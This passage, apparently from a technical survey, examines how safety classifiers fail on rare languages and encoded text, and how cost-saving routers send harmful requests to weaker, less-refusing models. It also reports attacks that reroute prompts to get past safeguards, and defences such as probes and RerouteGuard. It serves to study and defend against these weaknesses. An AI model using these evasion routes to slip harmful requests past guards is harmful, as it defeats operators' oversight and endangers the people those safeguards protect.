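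The largest commercial models barely changed their verdicts, which would make them attractive as a second stage, but the evidence for rare languages is thin. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did not run Claude Sonnet 5 on Swahili or Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave identical verdicts in every language, but it also gave the same verdicts when they withheld the user's request, so its verdicts didn't depend on the request or its language. Qwen 3.8 27B, an open model, is more encouraging because it lost no recall in Swahili or Amharic, although it may also have relied mainly on the action.

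The gaps are larger in tests where more of the text is in a rare language. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) built conversations from questions that 155 African experts, including doctors, teachers and lawyers, had written to provoke unsafe answers. Each conversation comes with a set of rules, and the guard has to decide whether the AI assistant broke them. The researchers compared English with ten African languages, once with the rules left in English and once with the rules translated too. The scores are F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, shown here out of 100.

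| Model | All in English | African conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3Guard (8 billion) | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard (7 billion) | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard (8 billion) | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (120 billion) | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
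| DeepSeek-3.1 (671 billion) | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

The researchers generated one compliant and one rule-breaking conversation from each question. If the final test set stayed about evenly split, a guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67, and several of these guards would do no better than that in African languages. When everything was in an African language, the models misclassified 24% of conversations in Swahili, 32% in Zulu and 44% in Nyanja.

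The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did much worse than the smaller one when the rules were translated, so larger models were not always more reliable. Leaving the rules in English helped most of the stronger models, and an operator can do that at no cost.

The number of languages a guard covers is therefore a poor guide to how well it works in them. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, PolyGuard reports coverage of 17 languages and Qwen3Guard of 119, and the developers of such guards rely heavily on machine-translated English data. (PolyGuard is a guard model, unrelated to the Poly-Guard benchmark.)

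Recall can be low even in common languages. *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen et al., 2026) generated test requests directly in 13 language settings, including Arabic, German, Japanese and Turkish, from rules extracted from local AI regulations and guidelines. Qwen3Guard's 8-billion-parameter version caught 44% of the plain violations and 4% of those rewritten to look like professional or official enquiries. PolyGuard caught 67% and 21%. The best existing guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught 94% and 72%, but it was given the relevant rule, and it flagged 27% of the harmless requests that closely resembled the plain violations. Much of the shortfall probably comes from unfamiliar local rules rather than language, and a test that only translates English prompts would miss that weakness.

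### How reliable are the translations?

Most of these results depend on translations, and a bad translation can distort them in either direction. If a translator turns a dangerous request into an innocent one, a guard that correctly lets it through appears to have missed an attack. Zhang and colleagues found examples in a widely used benchmark, including a request about hot-wiring a car that had become one about warming it. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 translated prompts and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible and another 66 with notable problems, 11% in all. Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in $\tau_{iL}$, so mistranslation accounts for some extreme cases but not for the general pattern.

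Demirkiran and Ernstberger used two AI models to check that each translated request still described the same task. People then read all the German, French and Turkish versions, but for Swahili and Amharic the researchers relied on translations back into English. Abdullahi and colleagues scored their machine translations automatically, asked native speakers of four languages to review 20 examples each, and used those reviews to set a quality threshold for every language. They dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka, because it scored so badly. That was sensible, but the benchmark therefore leaves out the kind of language in which translation systems, and perhaps guards, perform worst.

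Automatic checks can fail in rare languages. In a pilot for *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard trained on 46 languages, an AI model rejected 29 of 30 Amharic translations that manual review had found accurate. The developers then turned off this check for several African languages and kept simpler filters for refusals and repetitive text.

The models that judge whether an answer was harmful have a similar weakness. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026) compared two automatic judges with human annotators on 50 harmful prompts per language. One judge, Qwen Guard, agreed with the annotators on every Korean example but only 70% of the Swahili examples. With so few examples, the true figure for Swahili could plausibly be from the mid-50s to about 80%. Even at 80%, the judge would make more errors than many of the models it grades.

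### A rare language is not suspicious, but a code may be

An operator who can't read a message could simply treat it as dangerous. Whether that is reasonable depends on how many innocent people write that way. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message in form $F$ is harmful are

$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid F)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid F)} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(F \mid \text{harmful})}{P(F \mid \text{harmless})}.$$

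Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful. Attackers use a certain rare language for 5 of the 100, and 1% of ordinary users speak it. If the operator flags the whole language, it catches 5 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. Now suppose attackers also use an unusual encoding for 5 of the 100. If the operator flags that encoding, it again catches 5 harmful requests, but only 10 harmless ones. These numbers are invented, but they show why an operator can be justified in flagging an encoding and not a language, even when attackers use both equally often.

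The term "rare language" can also mislead, because it refers to languages with little training text, even if many people speak them. Zhang and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, although more than 200 million people speak it. Flagging every prompt in such a language would give its speakers refusals or weaker models regardless of what they asked. Leaving the language unprotected is also unfair, since Bengali speakers are the people most likely to receive a harmful answer in Bengali.

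A classifier can learn this kind of discrimination by accident. In an early version of *HaloGuard 1.0*, the developers translated only the harmful training examples, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It rated a Chinese sentence about nice weather as almost certainly unsafe. A filter that flags improbable text could have the same bias if its probability estimates are based mainly on English.

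Encodings also have ordinary uses. Programmers paste encoded data when debugging software, and agents find it in files and web pages. An encoding that is suspicious in a homework chatbot may be routine in a coding tool, so the operator has to estimate $P(F \mid \text{harmless})$ from its own traffic. Even with that estimate, the warning sign justifies a closer check more easily than a refusal.

### Which defences help?

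#### Translating or decoding first

The most direct remedy is to convert every message into plain English before classifying it. The operator can then use its best-tested classifier for all languages. None of the studies above measured such a pipeline from end to end, but the translation errors in them suggest what might go wrong.

Suppose the classifier's recall is 0.96 in English and 0.50 in a rare language. If 11% of translations are faulty, the share that native speakers reported in the benchmark, and the classifier misses all of them, recall on translated text would be $0.89 \times 0.96 = 0.85$, much better than 0.50. The 11% figure comes from translations from English into three widely spoken languages, so it may be too low for a language like Tumbuka.

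A translator can also fail on the harmful requests that the pipeline needs to catch. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the models used as translators typically refused 5% to 20% of harmful examples, and more in low-resource languages. It also describes having to screen for translations that softened or summarized the request. In a live pipeline, a refusal to translate would be evidence that the message needs a closer look. A softened translation is worse because it removes evidence of harm without any sign that the request has changed.

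Translation also takes more compute than classification, because a translator has to write out the whole message again, one token at a time, while a classifier can read it once and produce a single label. Translating only messages in languages that the classifier handles badly would limit the extra compute, but speakers of those languages would wait longer for every answer.

Decoding takes less compute and is more exact when the format is standard, because a short program can reverse it without interpreting the content. Recognizing the format is harder, since a decoder handles only the formats its designers anticipated, while the main model may be able to work out others from context. Operators can keep the original text alongside the decoded version so a failed conversion doesn't hide anything.

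#### Training on more languages

Multilingual training data helps. The guard in *CultureGuard*, trained on about 387,000 examples in nine languages, scored 31% higher than an earlier English guard on multilingual safety tests. Developers may not need examples in every language. *CREST* (2025) grouped 100 languages by similarity and trained a small classifier on 13 high-resource ones chosen to represent the groups. This saves much translation, but it assumes that what the classifier learns will transfer within each group.

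Adding languages can also create new errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* corrected its bias against non-Latin scripts by translating harmful and harmless examples in pairs. The correction worked only partly, as the results for its two models show:

| Language group | Harmful missed (0.8 billion parameters) | Harmless flagged (0.8 billion) | Harmful missed (4 billion) | Harmless flagged (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
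| English | 0.3% | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| European and Semitic | 1.0% | 16.2% | 1.3% | 12.7% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 1.4% | 22.5% | 1.9% | 17.6% |
| Arabic-script | 2.0% | 22.9% | 2.6% | 17.8% |
| Indic | 5.8% | 68.5% | 9.3% | 60.7% |
| Southeast Asian | 8.7% | 62.7% | 12.0% | 52.6% |

In the last two groups, the smaller model flagged about two-thirds of harmless prompts and still missed more harmful ones than in any other group. A different threshold wouldn't fix both errors, so the classifier needs to get better at distinguishing harmful prompts from harmless ones. The developers blame a shortage of harmful training examples in these languages. Their figures don't fit that explanation very well, because harmful examples made up an even smaller share of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data (25.4%, compared with 28.7% for Indic languages). The underlying model is weaker in Indic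 and Southeast Asian languages, which may matter more. The training data included seven African languages, but the breakdown has no row for them.

Training on more languages can also weaken a classifier in English. At one stage, the volume of harmless translated text in the *HaloGuard* training data reduced the model's recall on harmful English prompts. The developers fixed this by capping the number of examples from each non-English language. Their data still contains no messages that mix languages, although many multilingual people write that way. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites evidence that mixed-language requests elicit unsafe behaviour more often than English ones.

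#### Reading the model's own activations

If the main model understands a message that the classifier can't read, the classifier can use the model's understanding. Verma and colleagues built an activation probe on this principle. They first looked for a layer of the model in which a sentence and its translation produce similar activations. For $N$ English sentences $e_i$ and their translations $l_i$, they scored each layer by

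$$U = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \cos(e_i, l_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \cos(e_i, l_j),$$

where $\cos$ measures the similarity between the activations for two sentences. The first term is the average similarity of true translations, and the second is the average similarity of unrelated pairs. A high score means that the layer represents what a sentence means more than which language it is in. In Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, the best layer was the 57th of 81.

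They then trained a small classifier on that layer's activations, using 2,800 English examples and their translations into half of the 73 languages and encodings in the study. It averaged 86% accuracy on the 53 human languages and 73% on the 20 encodings. On languages and encodings outside its training data, it averaged 82%, compared with 75% for a version of PolyGuard they had retrained on the same languages.

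The probe also adds very little computation. It took 0.04 seconds on a benchmark that took the fastest separate guard 4.85 seconds. The probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company has for its own models but an outside customer usually doesn't.

The main attraction of this defence is that its accuracy tends to follow the model's own understanding, whereas a separate classifier has no such link to the model's abilities. Verma and colleagues tested how well Llama could judge whether sentences in each language were positive or negative, and found that the probe generally worked better in the languages where Llama did better. The defence should therefore tend to fail on the forms of text in which the model is least useful to an attacker.

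But the link isn't perfect. Llama's layers represented encoded text much less consistently than human languages. When the researchers hid harmful requests inside computer code, a probe trained only on ordinary English did little better than chance. After they gave it a few examples, it was nearly always right. A related probe for images detected only 0.4% of harmful requests in one set of pictures that contained encoded text. Probes seem to learn a new form quickly, but somebody has to notice that form first. Fixed benchmarks also don't show how the probe would do against attackers who adapt to it, as attackers have done to defeat other probes.

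#### Escalating what the classifier can't read

A pipeline can compensate for gaps in its first-stage classifier by sending the messages that classifier is likely to misjudge to a stronger check. A small language-identification program could route all messages in poorly covered languages this way, along with any encoded text that the decoder doesn't recognize. For the two-stage pair that averages 1.3 units of compute per request, sending another 2% of traffic to the second check, at three units each, would raise the average to 1.36, about 5% more.

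This is a small drawback compared with the benefit of closing a gap that could cut recall to 0.50, provided that the second check can read those languages. Operators shouldn't assume it can, because the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored poorly in African languages. Deciding which messages to escalate is also harder when messages mix languages.

Whether this treatment is fair depends on what happens after escalation. Suppose a first stage with HaloGuard's 68.5% false positive rate receives 1,000 harmless requests in Indic languages, each from a different person. If the service refuses everything it flags, 685 people get no answer, and if it falls back to a weaker model, all 685 get that model instead. If it sends flagged requests to a second check that wrongly flags 2% of them, about 14 people are refused and the other 671 notice at most a short delay. The second check will probably make more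 mistakes in these languages than in English, but its error rate would have to be very high to do as much damage as the alternatives. Longer delays for some languages are still unequal treatment, so escalation works best as a temporary measure while developers improve the first stage.

### Do poorer answers limit the harm?

An attacker gains little from getting past every safeguard if the answer is useless. Early models wrote badly in many languages and often made mistakes with encoded text, which gave some protection. The disguises that Cunningham and colleagues tested on Claude Opus 4 also made its answers less useful.

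This protection now looks weak for human languages. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4.1 mini, a small model by current standards, misunderstood 0.32% of the Javanese prompts and none in the other nine languages. Answering a technical question correctly is harder than understanding it, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's output quality varies by language. But an attacker can tolerate clumsy prose if the technical content is right.

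Encoded text probably still impairs the model more. Llama 3.3's accuracy at classifying sentences as positive or negative fell close to chance in some encodings, and a model that can't follow a simple sentence is unlikely to give reliable instructions for a complicated task. Llama 3.3 is from 2024, though, and newer models may do better.

Even if the proportional loss stayed the same, it would protect less as models improved. Let $A$ be a model's ability on a dangerous task when asked plainly, $s$ the share of that ability that survives the change of form, and $T$ the level at which its help becomes dangerous. Poor answers limit the harm only while

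$$s \times A < T.$$

If $T$ is 60 and $s$ is one half, a model with an ability of 100 is reduced to 50, which is below $T$. A later model with an ability of 150 is reduced to 75, which is above $T$, even though the change of form still halves its ability. Anthropic judged that Fable 5's underlying model could give a malicious actor significant help with biology, so a moderate loss of quality is not a dependable safeguard for models like this.

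Operators can estimate $s$ by asking the model ordinary technical questions in each language and encoding. The languages and encodings that most need attention are those in which the model still answers well but the classifier's recall is low.

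## Do model routers send harmful requests to less safe models?

A cost-saving model router estimates whether a cheap model would answer a request well enough. Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, it isn't designed to detect danger or dangerous topics. Many harmful requests look easy enough for the cheap model, and in several tests, routers sent most of them to the model least likely to refuse, with no attacker involved.

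### How a router scores a request

The routers in *RouteLLM* estimate the strong model's chance of winning and compare it with a threshold. They learned to make this estimate mainly from 80,000 votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare answers from two models, and from 120,000 synthetic examples. Zhang and colleagues, who developed the RerouteGuard defence, describe how each type of router makes its estimate.

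A matrix factorization router represents each model and each query as a list of numbers. It combines the lists into a predicted quality score $\delta(M, q)$ for model $M$ on query $q$, then converts the difference between the two models' scores into a probability:

$$P(\text{strong wins} \mid q) = \sigma\big(\delta(M_s, q) - \delta(M_w, q)\big).$$

A BERT router uses a small, older language model to estimate the probabilities that the strong model wins, the two models tie, or the weak model wins. A language-model judge, here a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, predicts how the weak model's answer would score from 1 to 5. The strong model's probability of winning is 1 minus the probability of a 4 or a 5. A fourth type needs no training of its own because it looks up similar past queries and gives the closest ones the most weight.

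Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The outputs below are invented, but the thresholds are ones that Zhang and colleagues used for a multiple-choice exam.

| Router | Output | Probability that the strong model wins | Threshold | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | Quality scores of 1.2 (strong) and 2.4 (weak) | σ(−1.2) = 0.23 | 0.24 | Weak model |
| BERT | Strong wins 0.45, tie 0.35, weak wins 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.59 | Weak model |
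| Language-model judge | Score of 4: 0.36, score of 5: 0.45 | 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 | 0.20 | Weak model |

The thresholds differ because Zhang and colleagues set each one at the router's median score to send half of the questions to each model. Operators do something similar when they choose a threshold that keeps the share of calls to the expensive model within a budget. A threshold therefore depends on the traffic used to set it, and harmful requests can score quite differently from that traffic.

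Two of the routers score harmful prompts lower than ordinary ones, so harmful prompts are more likely to go to the weak, less safe model. The matrix factorization router's median score was 0.10 on Zhang and colleagues' harmful prompts, compared with 0.16 to 0.26 on three ordinary benchmarks. The BERT router's median was 0.42 on the harmful prompts, compared with 0.51 to 0.59 on the benchmarks. If an operator set either router's threshold at its median score for any of these benchmarks, at least half of the harmful prompts would go to the weak model. The language-model judge's median for harmful prompts fell within its range for the benchmarks, and the similarity router's medians were all about the same.

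### Difficulty is not danger

Most plainly harmful requests are short and use everyday words, so a router trained to recognize hard questions is unlikely to classify them as hard. The strong model's extra ability at mathematics or programming has little to do with whether it should refuse them.

The training data may make the problem worse. If a strong model refuses a harmful request and a weak one answers it, some voters will prefer the answer. A router trained on those votes would correctly predict that the weak model "wins" on such requests. None of these studies tested this explanation directly, but Kassem and colleagues found a pattern that fits it. Of 48 harmful prompts that a router sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled training examples that also favoured the weak model. They suggest this could be a sign of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour planted through the training data, but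 ordinary voting seems a more likely cause.

The ranking of models can also change when safety is the measure. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 open models on ordinary tasks and on security tests, which covered harmful requests, malicious instructions, privacy and bias. The model that ranked first for security was ninth for usefulness, and another that ranked fourth for usefulness was ninth for security. One programming model's usefulness rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the limit on its answer length grew to about 4,000 tokens, but its security score peaked at a limit of 120.

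They then trained seven existing router designs and their own, SCRouter, on a mixture of the two kinds of query. They scored each router on a scale where 0 means choosing at random and 100 means making the best possible choice on every query. R2-Router, the best existing design on familiar queries, scored 0.3 on security queries from unfamiliar sources, and several others did worse than random. SCRouter's three versions scored between 46 and 50 on those queries.

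SCRouter does better because it predicts usefulness $\hat{Q}_U$ and security $\hat{Q}_S$ separately for each option. A small classifier estimates the probability $w$ that the query is a security matter, and the router combines the two predictions:

$$\hat{Q} = (1 - w)\,\hat{Q}_U + w\,\hat{Q}_S.$$

Suppose model A scores 0.8 for usefulness and 0.3 for security, while model B scores 0.6 and 0.9. With a security weight of $w = 0.9$, A gets 0.35 and B gets 0.87, so the request goes to B. If disguising the request lowers $w$ to 0.1, A gets 0.75 and B gets 0.63, so the request goes to A. The classifier that sets $w$ therefore has the usual weaknesses of a first-stage classifier. The benchmark contains jailbreaks and injected instructions, but Zhang, Huang and colleagues do not report testing this classifier against deliberate attempts to fool it.

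### The DSC benchmark

Kassem and colleagues built the most direct test of where routers send harmful requests. Their DSC benchmark ("diverse, simple, and categorized") covers coding, mathematics, translation, factual questions, general instructions, privacy and safety. Many of the questions are deliberately easy, such as a single subtraction or sorting three numbers. A router that chose models by difficulty would send these to the cheap model.

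They tested three open-source routers of the types in the table above and two commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service. One Amazon router chooses between two Llama 3 models from Meta, and the other chooses between Claude 3 Haiku and the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figures are the share of each kind of request that went to the stronger model.

| Router | Simple code | Simple arithmetic | Translation | Writing | Harmful prompts |
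|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorization | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 4% |
| BERT | 100% | 98% | 94% | 45% | 8% |
| Language-model judge | 92% | 100% | 98% | 55% | 48% |
| Amazon, Meta models | 32% | 70% | 65% | 75% | 69% |
| Amazon, Anthropic models | 30% | 64% | 80% | 70% | 10% |

The open-source routers routed prompts mostly by subject. They sent almost all code and arithmetic, however trivial, to the strong model, and the BERT router sent 92% of the harmful prompts to the weak one. Adding mathematical or programming keywords to questions about other subjects changed 98% of the routing decisions. Adjusting the threshold didn't fix this. Raising it cut the share of mathematics questions sent to the strong model from 100% to zero, but also sent more role-play requests to the weak one.

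The harmful set has only 50 prompts, so the difference between 4% and 8% is two prompts. The gap between those routers and the language-model judge is much too large to be chance. The judge may do better because a larger language model picks up more of a request's meaning, though its 48% is still no better than a coin toss.

In the open-source tests, routing harmful prompts to the weak model made the system much less safe, because the weak model, Mistral-7B, answered every harmful prompt, while GPT-4o refused all the plainly worded ones. With the matrix factorization router, about 96% of the plainly worded prompts would have received a harmful answer, compared with none if GPT-4o had handled them all. The gap was smaller for prompts that used persuasion techniques, because GPT-4o answered 60% of those.

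The commercial results are harder to interpret because Kassem and colleagues do not report how often Claude 3 Haiku or the smaller Llama model complied with the harmful prompts routed to them. Sending 90% of harmful prompts to Haiku is a safety failure only if Haiku refuses them less reliably than Sonnet, and Anthropic trains both models to refuse.

### The GPT-5 router and its replacement

GPT-5's router, the best-known one deployed, chose between gpt-5-thinking and a faster model, gpt-5-main. OpenAI trained it continuously on when users switched models by hand, which answers they preferred and whether answers were correct. When users reached their usage limits, smaller versions of the two models answered instead.

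OpenAI tested both models with known jailbreaks. The table gives the share of attempts that produced unsafe output.

| Type of request | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main |
|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 0.5% | 6.6% |
| Violence | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 0.1% | 2.2% |
| Sexual content | 0.5% | 3.3% |

Most attempts failed against both models, but they succeeded between about 7 and 50 times as often against the fast one. Of 1,000 jailbreak attempts about non-violent crime, roughly 5 would succeed against gpt-5-thinking and 66 against gpt-5-main. A user who could get the router to choose gpt-5-main would therefore have a better chance of a successful jailbreak. Zhang and colleagues cite a report from Adversa AI, a security company, that users could steer harmful requests to a less secure model, but did not test the GPT-5 router themselves.

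OpenAI has since removed most of this router. On December 11, 2025, it stopped switching models automatically for users of its free and cheapest paid plans, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Those users got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast model, by default. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reported that the change affected hundreds of millions of people.

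Automatic switching lasted longer elsewhere. When GPT-5.5 was current, the Instant model could still pass a request to the Thinking model, though users could turn this off. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced that one model would give Plus and Pro subscribers both quick answers and deeper reasoning, with a slider to choose the amount of thinking. Free users got a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and a button for harder questions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the same arrangement for GPT-6, with GPT-6 Sol covering every thinking level except the most expensive. Business customers have a setting that adds thinking automatically.

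This comes close to OpenAI's stated plan at GPT-5's launch to merge the router's functions into a single model. It removes most of the risk that a harmful request reaches a different, less safe model, although a model might refuse less reliably when it thinks for less time. For free users, the December change meant that attackers could no longer manipulate which model handled a request, but it also sent every request to the fast model, which in GPT-5's case was more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

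The one remaining automatic switch is that ChatGPT may continue with another model when users exhaust an allowance. On one Pro plan, it moves from GPT-6 Pro to GPT-5.6 Thinking. Users can trigger this switch without fooling a classifier, so the replacement model needs to be safe enough by itself.

Routers are still common in other services. *MultiTurnRoute* (2026), which presents a platform for building and testing them, lists Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry as another commercial deployment. It also notes that the many earlier routers it surveys treat each query independently. In a long conversation, the last message may be "and what comes after that?", which looks easy and harmless without the messages before it.

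### Attacks on the router

Shafran and colleagues introduced the term "control-plane integrity" in January 2025. They borrowed "control plane" from computer networking, where it means the part of a network that decides where data goes. In an AI system, the control plane decides which models to call and with what input. It has integrity if adversarial requests can't subvert those decisions.

They express the operator's intention as a policy. For a cost-saving router, the policy might be that at most a share $\epsilon$ of $n$ requests goes to the strong model:

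$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbb{I}(\text{request } j \text{ goes to the strong model}) \le \epsilon,$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. Their main result is that an adversary could break such policies on both open-source and commercial routers, sending requests to the strong model without reducing the quality of its answers. They left attacks on safety to future work.

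A safety policy, which would limit the share of harmful requests that reach a less safe model, is much harder to enforce than a cost policy. An operator can count calls to the expensive model from its bills, but to count misrouted harmful requests it must already know which requests were harmful.

#### Which routers are fragile?

*Life-Cycle Routing Vulnerabilities of LLM Router* (Lin, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on three types of router during training and in use. The language-model router was the most vulnerable at both stages. In use, an attacker with no access to the router succeeded 69% of the time against the language-model router, 37% against matrix factorization and 30% against the similarity router. In training, an attacker who could submit false ratings to a public voting site succeeded 98% of the time against the language-model router and 86% against matrix factorization.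 The similarity router almost completely resisted the training attack, which Lin and colleagues attribute to its having no trained parameters to corrupt.

All of these attacks were meant to send easy questions to the strong model. For safety, the opposite direction is usually the important one, and the ranking changes there. Zhang and colleagues tried to divert their 250 harmful prompts from GPT-4o to the less safe Mixtral. The table shows the share of prompts that ended in a harmful answer.

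| Router | No attack on the router | Attacker sees the router's scores | Attacker has no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.2% | 52.4% | 47.3% |
| Matrix factorization | 42.8% | 73.4% | 63.7% |
| Similarity | 45.2% | 58.9% | 46.7% |
| Language-model judge | 40.4% | 39.5% | 50.8% |

Matrix factorization did worst, at 73.4%, close to the maximum of 76%, which is the rate for Mixtral alone. The language-model judge, which Lin and colleagues found the most fragile, resisted the attacker who could see its scores. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the text an attacker adds tends to make a request look more complicated, which pushes it towards the strong model. If the strong model is also the safer one, the attacker has to work against this tendency.

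The table's no-attack figures rest on a favourable assumption, because Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that half of the harmful prompts went to each model. In the test by Kassem and colleagues, the matrix factorization router sent 96% of plainly harmful prompts to the weak model without an attack. The successful attack in the table raised the share to 96.2%. The two tests used different thresholds and forms of prompt, but the comparison suggests that an attack may add little when a router's ordinary settings already favour the weak model.

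### RerouteGuard

Zhang and colleagues built RerouteGuard after studying three attack scenarios. In the first two, cost escalation and quality hijacking, an attacker intercepts other people's questions and alters them so that easy ones go to the expensive model or hard ones go to the cheap model. In the third, safety bypass, the attacker is the user.

Cost escalation was the easiest attack, with success rates near 90% or higher in many tests. It raised one system's score on school mathematics problems from 38 to about 58, so users would have received better answers at the operator's expense. Quality hijacking cut the same system's score to 15, but its success rate was below 60% in most tests.

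#### Why the routers choose wrongly

To explain the misrouting, Zhang and colleagues examined the activations of the language-model router. They added attack text to about 1,100 questions that the routers rated as simple and a similar number that they rated as complex. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, the altered questions formed a tight cluster, far from the unaltered simple questions and closer to the complex ones. The router apparently treated the added text as a sign of difficulty.

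This explains cost escalation well. It explains less about safety bypass, where the attacker needs a request to look simpler, and Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the analysis for that case. But the tight cluster suggested a defence, because a detector might learn to recognize altered requests by where they fall.

#### How the detector works

RerouteGuard checks each request before the router receives it. It uses a siamese network, which passes two texts through the same encoder. The encoder turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning and style. A classifier then compares the embeddings to predict whether the two texts belong to the same category, normal or altered.

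The training pairs come from 11,557 real questions that all four routers rated as simple, together with altered versions of them. Some pairs match a question with its own altered version. These are the hardest, because the texts differ only in what the attacker added. Training combines two penalties:

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.65\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{classification}} + 0.35\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrastive}}.$$

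The first penalizes wrong predictions about a pair. The second pulls together the embeddings of texts in the same category and pushes apart those of texts in different categories.

RerouteGuard compares each new request with four normal questions. A comparison counts against the request if the predicted probability of a mismatch is above 0.5, and the system blocks the request if more than half of the comparisons count against it. This cut-off is fixed in the published algorithm, although the abstract describes the method as "adaptive thresholding". Only the choice of comparison questions varies. A tie lets the request through, so an attacker needs to pass only two of the four comparisons.

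Zhang and colleagues showed that the comparisons matter by training an ordinary classifier to judge each request alone. It did well on open-ended questions but misclassified more than 85% of the normal exam and mathematics questions as attacks.

#### The test results

Each test set was half normal and half altered questions. One came from the same source as the training data, and the others were a multiple-choice exam, school mathematics problems and a set of open-ended questions. RerouteGuard was at least 99% accurate against every attack on every test set. The alternatives did far worse. A filter for improbable text missed attacks written in fluent language, and Prompt Guard, a small detector from Meta, flagged nearly everything. Taking a vote among four routers hardly helped, because the same added text worked against all of them.

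RerouteGuard also takes only 0.009 seconds per request, less than any of the routers. Its false positives are a bigger drawback. It flagged about 4% of 11,421 legitimate questions that the routers rated as complex. At that rate, a service that received ten million such requests a day would block about 400,000 of them. An operator could avoid much of this harm by sending flagged requests to the safer model instead of blocking them. The operator would then pay for one expensive answer per false alarm.

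These tests leave out the scenario that matters most for safety, in which an attack sends a harmful request to the cheaper model. The detection experiments used ordinary questions, not the 250 harmful prompts, and the experiments on stopping attacks measured only whether easy questions reached the expensive model. The altered test questions used new attack text, but it came from the same three methods as the training examples. The result above 99% is good evidence that RerouteGuard recognizes those methods on harmless questions, but whether it would recognize attempts to reroute harmful requests is unknown.

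RerouteGuard also can't correct a router's ordinary mistakes. A plainly worded harmful request contains no attack on the router, so RerouteGuard will probably let it through. The router may then send it to the weak model, as most routers did in the DSC tests.

#### Attackers who knew about it

Zhang and colleagues tested two kinds of attackers who adapted to the detector, RerouteGuard. Attackers who could see the scores of both the router and RerouteGuard never succeeded. Those with full access to both succeeded 26% to 32% of the time, depending on the router. Without the defence, these attackers had succeeded 80% to 100% of the time.

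This is a substantial improvement even in the worst case. However, each kind of attacker used only one method of pursuing two goals at once, and a failed attempt doesn't prove that no attack would succeed. The tests again covered only cost escalation. Full access is a pessimistic assumption for an operator who keeps the detector private, but anyone who deploys a published version should plan around the higher figures.

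### Does misrouting matter if every model is safe?

Suppose a share $v$ of harmful requests goes to the weak model, which gives harmful answers at a rate $h_w$, and the rest go to the strong model, whose rate is $h_s$. The whole system's rate is

$$H = v\,h_w + (1 - v)\,h_s.$$

If an attack or a badly set threshold raises $v$ by $\Delta v$, then $H$ rises by $\Delta v\,(h_w - h_s)$, so the average damage from misrouting is proportional to the gap between the models, $h_w - h_s$. For Mixtral and GPT-4o the gap was 65.6 percentage points, so moving every harmful prompt from the safer model to the other would turn a fairly safe system into an unsafe one. For GPT-5's two models, the gap was 6.1 points on requests about non-violent crime.

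Closing the gap is probably a better investment than perfecting the router, because it helps against attackers and ordinary routing errors alike. An operator who chooses the models can start by leaving out any that barely refuse. But equal averages don't make the choice of model irrelevant. Imagine two models that each fail on 5% of harmful requests, with no relation between the requests that defeat one and those that defeat the other. A user stuck with either model succeeds 5% of the time. A user who can steer each request to whichever model will answer it succeeds on

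$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$$

of them. With five such models, the figure is about 23%. A larger pool gives an attacker who controls the route more weak spots to choose from, even if every model in it passes the same test.

The rates also don't measure how dangerous each answer is. A strong model that fails rarely may give more useful help when it does fail, which is why a fallback triggered by safety classifiers moves flagged requests to a less capable model. For a request that any model could answer, such as one for an abusive message, the model that refuses more reliably is safer. But if only the strongest model could answer a request well, the weak model may be safer even if it refuses less often. A router built to save money estimates neither how reliably each model would refuse nor how dangerous its answer would be.

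## Can routing inside a mixture-of-experts model weaken refusals?

A model router chooses among complete models once per request, while the gates inside a mixture-of-experts model choose among parts of that model for every token. Mixtral-8x7B has 32 layers, each with its own gate, so it selects experts 3,200 times to read a 100-token prompt. Several research groups have found that changing these selections can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, but they disagree about how much of a model's safety depends on the gates.

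### Top-k routing

Top-k routing runs only the $k$ experts that the gate scores highest for a token, and combines their outputs by weight. If $z_i$ is the score of expert $i$ and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of selected experts, many models use weights that sum to 1:

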